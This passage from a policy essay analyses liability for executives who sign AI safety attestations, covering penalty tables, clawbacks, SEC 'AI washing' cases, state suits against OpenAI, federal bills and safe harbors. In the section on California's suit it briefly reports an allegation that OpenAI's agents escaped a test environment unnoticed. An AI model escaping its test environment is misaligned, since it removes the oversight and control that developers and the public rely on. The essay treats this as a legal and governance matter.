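If executives found 50% of the errors without signing and 65% when they had to sign, the researchers would need about 170 briefings in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Each developer would have to supply nearly 60, so the study would have to include small updates as well as major launches. Because the same few executives would handle many briefings, the researchers would have to compare each person's signed and unsigned reviews. They could also count staff's written objections and survey staff anonymously about what they had left out.

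Finding an inserted error is easier than postponing a profitable launch, so the researchers should also record what happened when executives found real problems. There might be too few such cases for firm conclusions, but they would show whether any executive who had to sign was willing to postpone a launch.

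## What liability should attach to a false or careless attestation

An executive has little reason to postpone a profitable launch if a false signature carries almost no penalty. Suppose Pellworth's chief executive signs the statement from the earlier example, that Annex B gives all the test results, and a month later a journalist discovers that a failed test is missing from the annex. The executive may have known about the test and lied, may have signed without asking whether anything was missing, or may have questioned everyone who led a test and been deceived by one who hid the result.

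The annex misleads readers equally in all three cases, but the same penalty would not suit them all. A reasonable scheme might look like this:

| What happened | The signer | The company | An outside verifier who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The signer lied | Prison in serious cases, and a ban from running such a company | A fine larger than its gain, plus damages for any harm | Prosecution and loss of its license |
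| The signer did not make a proper inquiry | Loss of bonus and a civil fine, with a ban for repeating it | A smaller fine, plus damages for any harm | Damages up to the amount of its insurance |
| The signer was wrong after a proper inquiry | No punishment, but return of any pay that depended on the error | Prompt correction, plus damages if the model did harm | Prompt correction |

The best argument for imprisoning executives who lie is that they must serve the sentence themselves, whereas a company's fine is paid by its shareholders, including those who believed the lie. The best argument against it is that prosecutors often cannot prove what an executive knew, as in the case of HealthSouth's Richard Scrushy, who was acquitted. A ban from office is easier to obtain. Two years after his acquittal, Scrushy settled a civil case with the SEC for $81 million and accepted a ban from running public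 companies.

Carelessness deserves a penalty because a law that punishes only lies rewards executives for not asking questions. The main objection is that any question an executive failed to ask looks obvious after an accident, and AI developers have no customary list of questions. A regulator could answer much of this objection by publishing a minimum list of checks in advance, such as reading the change log and speaking to whoever led each test. The penalties also need to be larger than those that Centro's chairman and TSB's former technology chief received.

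The case for making the company pay regardless of fault is much stronger than the case for punishing an executive who signed carefully. The company earned money from the release and the victims did nothing wrong, although this liability may lead it to withhold some useful models. Supporters of punishing even careful signers argue that executives can stage an inquiry, and that courts would no longer have to decide how hard an executive had really tried. But an executive with no defense gains less by asking questions and has more reason to refuse to sign anything useful. Even the rules behind John Park's conviction and the UK's vehicle offenses leave an individual some defense.

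### Returning pay without personal fault

Section 304 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act already requires some executives to repay money even if they did nothing wrong themselves. When misconduct forces a public company to restate its accounts, the chief executive and chief financial officer must repay any bonus or share-based pay they received in the 12 months after the company first published the faulty accounts, along with any profit from selling its shares in that period. Only the SEC can enforce the section.

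Section 304 does not specify whose misconduct it means. A federal appeals court considered that question in a case about Basin Water, a maker of water treatment units. The SEC alleged that Basin had counted sales that were not final, and sales to buyers who paid with loans that nobody could reasonably expect them to repay. After chief executive Peter Jensen and finance chief Thomas Tekulve left in 2008, the company restated two years of accounts. A trial judge cleared both men and ruled that they owed nothing under section 304 because the restatement had not resulted from their own misconduct.

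The Ninth Circuit disagreed. In *U.S. SEC v. Jensen*, Judge Clifton (2016) wrote that the officers must repay whether the misconduct was theirs or someone else's at the company. According to Pillsbury's *Ninth Circuit Clarifies Whose Misconduct Triggers SOX 304*, this was the first appeals court to decide whose misconduct triggers repayment, and it relied on the act's wording and legislative history. The court also held that the SEC can sue officers who certify false statements, not only those who fail to certify. It sent the case back for a jury trial, so the ruling did not establish that either man had done anything wrong.

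The court could accept this harsh-sounding rule because it treats the repayment as equitable, meaning it takes back money instead of punishing anyone. An executive whose bonus depended on inflated profits would not have earned it if the accounts had been right. The law firm Parker Poe (2016) adds that the ruling gives chief executives and finance chiefs more reason to review what they sign. Under a newer SEC rule, listed companies must recover excess incentive pay after a restatement even if there was no misconduct, and may not insure or reimburse the executives who repay it.

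There is some evidence that such repayment rules, known as clawbacks, work, though it comes from companies that adopted them voluntarily. Lilian Chan and three colleagues found in 2012 that companies restated their accounts less often after adopting clawbacks. In 2015 they found that executives at such companies relied more on business decisions that raise reported profits, as executives did after Sarbanes-Oxley.

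A clawback would suit AI attestations fairly well. If an evaluator at Pellworth had hidden the failed test, the chief executive would return the launch bonus but keep the job and face no accusation. Deciding what should trigger repayment is harder. Simpson Thacher (2016) notes that section 304 applies only when a company is required to restate its accounts, and AI developers have no accepted rule for when they must restate a safety report. If the company decided this itself, its executives could keep their bonuses by not correcting the report. A regulator or an outside verifier should therefore be able to declare a report materially wrong.

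### What false claims about AI have cost so far

The United States has already punished false statements about AI, mostly ones made to investors. Lawyers call this "AI washing", which means exaggerating what a company's AI does or claiming to have AI that doesn't exist. The law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* traces the SEC's cases back to March 2024, when two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle charges that they had advertised AI abilities they did not have.

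The SEC soon began to charge founders. In June 2024 it sued Ilit Raz, the founder of the recruitment company Joonko. *AI Washing Enforcement Continues, Highlighting Risks to Companies and Investors*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, explains that this was the first such case the SEC filed without a settlement, and that the agency's enforcement director called it an "old school" fraud with new buzzwords. In another case, prosecutors said that Kubient, an advertising technology company, had reported revenue for work its AI fraud detector never did. Its former chief executive pleaded guilty and, Quinn Emanuel reports, was sentenced to a year and a day in prison.

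The government has continued to bring these cases under President Trump. In February 2025, the SEC set up a unit for cyber and emerging technologies, according to Nisli (2026). On April 9, 2025, the SEC sued Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, and prosecutors charged him with crimes. Leiva, Kernisky and Magee (2025) describe these as the administration's first AI washing cases. Saniger allegedly raised more than $40 million by telling investors that Nate's AI completed purchases on its own, when people were doing most of the work.

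A case from August 2026 shows how little a careless statement can cost. GenesisAI had raised over $5.3 million from more than 4,000 investors, partly on revenue projections that reached $250 million. The SEC alleged that the company and its founder, Archil Cheishvili, should have known that the projections had no reasonable basis. It did not have to prove that they knew, because the part of the Securities Act it used covers negligence. According to the SEC's *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili* (2026), the founder agreed, without admitting the allegations, to pay a $50,000 penalty and return another $50,000 with interest. The two $50,000 sums equal about 2% of what investors had put in.

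All of these cases concerned facts that somebody at the company could easily have checked, such as whether people or software placed an order. None of them required a court to decide whether a model was safe. They are good precedents for punishing false claims about process and evidence, but they offer little guidance on how courts would treat a mistaken judgment about a frontier model's safeguards.

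### When a lie is worth telling

A $50,000 penalty may worry the founder of a small company, but a frontier developer can gain far more from a lie. Suppose that fixing a safety problem would delay a launch at a cost of $100 million, and that a false attestation would avoid the delay. If regulators catch one such lie in ten, the company's expected penalty is a tenth of the actual one. The expected penalty equals the gain when

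0.1 × penalty = $100 million

so the penalty must be $1 billion. If the company also has to surrender the $100 million when caught, the fine on top can fall to $900 million, because it still keeps its gain nine times out of ten.

| Penalty if caught | Expected penalty | Share of the $100 million gain |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million, California's maximum per violation | $100,000 | 0.1% |
| $3 million, New York's maximum for a later violation | $300,000 | 0.3% |
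| $1 million a day for 100 days | $10 million | 10% |
| $1 million a day for 1,000 days | $100 million | 100% |

The daily rate comes from the FRONTIER Act, whose sponsors had proposed the same rate in June 2026 in a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* contrasts the draft's rate with the states' much lower limits. Even at the FRONTIER Act's rate, a single false statement would have to remain uncorrected for nearly three years before the penalty canceled the gain. Ten violations would reach the same total in 100 days. The EU's limit of 3% of worldwide turnover reaches $1 billion once a company's annual sales exceed about $33 billion.

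Catching more lies would make enormous fines unnecessary. If whistleblowers and outside verifiers exposed half of the lies, a $200 million penalty would be enough to deter lying.

A much smaller penalty can deter carelessness. Suppose that a proper inquiry costs $50,000 in staff time, that signing without one produces a false statement one time in five, and that regulators again catch one false statement in ten. A company that skips the inquiry then has a one-in-fifty chance of being penalized, so a penalty of $2.5 million, which is within New York's limit, makes the inquiry worthwhile. But this calculation holds only if the company skips the inquiry just to save staff time. A company that suspects the inquiry would turn up bad news also avoids the $100 million delay by not asking.

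If an executive's $5 million bonus depends on the launch and a lie is caught one time in ten, the personal fine needed to deter the lie is $50 million, which many executives could not pay. Clawing back the bonus is not enough, because a liar would still keep it nine times out of ten. Prison and bans from office are therefore useful even if deterrence is the only goal.

### Harm that nobody could pay for

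Fines and damages also deter too little when the harm exceeds the company's assets. Suppose a developer has $20 billion and its new model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a $500 billion catastrophe. The expected harm is $500 million, but the developer can lose only its $20 billion, so its own expected loss is $20 million. It would expect to save money by skipping a $50 million safeguard that removed the danger. Raising the damages to $1 trillion would not change that incentive, since the company would be bankrupt either way.

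Insurance can help because the company pays the premium before anything goes wrong. An insurer that had to cover the first $20 billion would want to know whether the safeguards worked and could charge more if they didn't. The US nuclear industry has such a system. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) explains that the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits liability for a nuclear accident to the most insurance the industry can get. Victims get paid quickly, but the limit does not reduce the damage an accident causes. After a large accident, every reactor operator in the country has to contribute, so each has a reason to care about the others' safety. AI developers could form a similar pool, though nobody has the records needed to set premiums for a catastrophe that has never happened.

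The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts award punitive damages when a smaller accident reveals a risk of catastrophe. If a model caused $1 million of damage in a way that could easily have been catastrophic, the developer would also pay for the harm it had risked, while it still had money to do so. But a judge or jury would have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that did not happen, and US courts generally strike down punitive damages that are far larger than the actual loss.

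Penalties for false attestations do not require that estimate because they do not depend on harm. The SEC charged Delphia without having to show that anyone had lost money, and a state can fine a developer for a false safety report even if the model never hurts anyone. Such penalties cannot compensate the victims of a catastrophe, but regulators can impose them years before one happens.

### California and Florida against OpenAI

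California's November suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack rests mainly on what the company did. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and broke its own internal policies. It also calls the company's assurances about monitoring and secure test environments misleading. The suit invokes California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. Boone reports that the attorney general wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

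The suit names no executive. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and "Does 1-100", placeholders for others the state may identify later. According to the complaint, OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped. For an individual signer, whether the signs were ignored or missed could determine whether a false attestation was reckless or an honest mistake. The state does not have to settle this because the Unfair Competition Law does not require proof that anyone intended to deceive.

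This makes the suit easier to bring, but also means the state could win without anyone finding out who at OpenAI knew what. If someone had signed an attestation that the test environment was isolated, investigators would have had a person to question. That person would not necessarily have lied, since OpenAI has maintained that it learned of the attack from Hugging Face.

Florida took the opposite approach in June. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) names Sam Altman and five OpenAI companies, and seeks to hold Altman personally liable for "reckless and willful conduct". The state alleges that he directed ChatGPT's design and safety policies and chose its features. It also alleges that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as reliable without disclosing that it can be wrong. The Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices* lists the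 ten counts, which include deceptive practices, negligence, product liability and fraudulent misrepresentation. Florida wants up to $10,000 for each violation, plus damages and the return of profits, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

Florida's case against Altman depends on showing what he personally decided, because he signed no safety certificate. If he had signed one, the state could have compared its wording with what he knew, and he could have pointed to the questions he asked before signing.

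### Liability bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act would punish inaccurate reports, whether or not anyone was harmed. The AI LEAD Act, which Senator Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, would instead let injured people sue developers in federal court. The bill's text, the U.S. Senate's *To establish legal standards for advanced artificial intelligence products* (2025), would require them to show that the developer designed the product carelessly, failed to give reasonable warnings, made an express warranty that the product did not meet, or sold it in an unreasonably dangerous condition. They would also have to show that this caused their harm.

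The warranty rule matters most for attestations because the bill defines a warranty to include any "material, positive statement" about the product. If Pellworth attested that its filter blocks dangerous biology requests, and someone hurt people with an answer that got past the filter, the company could be liable even if everyone there had believed the claim. If it attested that the model refused 1,988 of 2,000 requests in a test, the victims could not base a warranty claim on that statement, because it was true. The bill would therefore create liability for false claims about outcomes but not for accurate reports of evidence. A developer that said nothing could still be liable for failing to warn users.

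The fourth route is strict liability, which applies even if the developer "exercised all possible care". But in most design-defect cases, the victim must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, which can be nearly as hard as proving negligence. The bill partly allows for the explanation gap by letting a court infer a defect from an accident of a kind that defects ordinarily cause, even if no one identifies the specific fault.

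The bill also lets a court hold the company that used a model liable in the developer's place if the developer cannot pay. This would give business customers a strong reason to ask about a developer's finances and insurance. But the bill does not mention officers or attestations, so any liability for the signer would have to come from other laws.

In 2026, Senator Marsha Blackburn proposed *The Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine intelligence by Eliminating Regulatory Interstate Chaos Across American Industry Act* (the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act). The bill would require chatbot developers to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harm to users, and the Federal Trade Commission would set minimum safeguards. Its title on liability has nearly the same headings as Durbin's bill. So a Republican and a Democrat have both proposed making developers liable for harm, although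 neither bill has become law.

### Safe harbors for candid companies

Heavier liability gives a company more reason to hide its problems. A safe harbor rule, which would spare a company from penalties for problems it discloses, could reduce that incentive. Kierans and colleagues suggest that limits on liability, like those for nuclear power, could also encourage developers to adopt strict safety standards voluntarily.

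The danger is that companies will meet the conditions only on paper. Kierans and colleagues cite research which found that Japan's nuclear industry, before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, complied formally while engaging in "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. An AI developer could similarly complete every form in a government template without anyone asking questions the template left out.

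US courts have long been reluctant to accept common practice as proof of reasonable care. In a 1932 case that Kierans and colleagues describe, a court held a tugboat's owner responsible for not having a working radio receiver, even though tugs commonly went without one, because a receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo. Durbin's bill similarly allows a product to be found defective even if it follows every safety rule, and it automatically treats a product that breaks a rule as defective for the risks that rule addresses.

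US aviation has a safe harbor that rewards disclosure more than paperwork. If pilots unintentionally break a rule and report it within ten days to a program run by NASA, the aviation regulator will generally not fine them or suspend their license. Crimes and accidents do not qualify. Pilots can't get this protection by filling in a form in advance, because they have to report a particular mistake after it happens.

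A safe harbor for AI attestations could follow the same principle. It would protect a company that disclosed a specific gap before anyone else found it, along with what the company would do about it and by when. Pellworth would qualify by reporting that nobody had tested its account monitor, but not by writing that "safeguards may not always be effective", which is true of every model. It would lose the protection if it had left out something its staff knew.

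The protection should cover penalties for misleading people, but not damages for harm. If an attacker got past the untested monitor, the state could not fine Pellworth for hiding a weakness it had disclosed. The victims could still argue that the company should not have released the model before anyone had tested the monitor. If the protection also covered damages, a developer could admit that its model was dangerous, release it, and owe nothing to the people it harmed.

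### Evidence on negligence and strict liability for signers

A negligence rule would punish only careless signers, while strict liability would punish everyone whose statement turns out to be false. The choice between them depends partly on whether courts can tell if an executive inquired properly before signing. Researchers could test this by giving several panels of judges and safety experts the same records of an executive's questions and the answers received, and telling only some of the panels that an accident followed. If the panels mostly agreed, and knowing about the accident made little difference to their verdicts, a negligence rule would be workable. If that knowledge changed most of the verdicts, a negligence rule would already amount to strict liability, but cases would take years longer to litigate.

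The right liability rule also depends on why attestations turn out to be false. Regulators could collect corrected safety reports and record whether a reasonable inquiry would have caught each error. If it would have caught nine in ten, a negligence rule would cover nearly everything a signer can influence. If most of the errors came from model behavior that nobody could explain or predict, strict liability would mainly punish signers for bad luck, and it would make more sense to hold the company that chose to release the model strictly liable instead.

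The strongest argument for strict liability would be evidence that it makes executives check more carefully. The planted-error experiment described earlier could test this. Some executives would lose part of a bonus for any error they missed, and others only if a panel found they had been careless. Strict liability would be worth considering if the first group found many more errors and their staff recorded just as many objections. If the first group found no more errors than the second, or their staff began to write less down, negligence would be the better rule.
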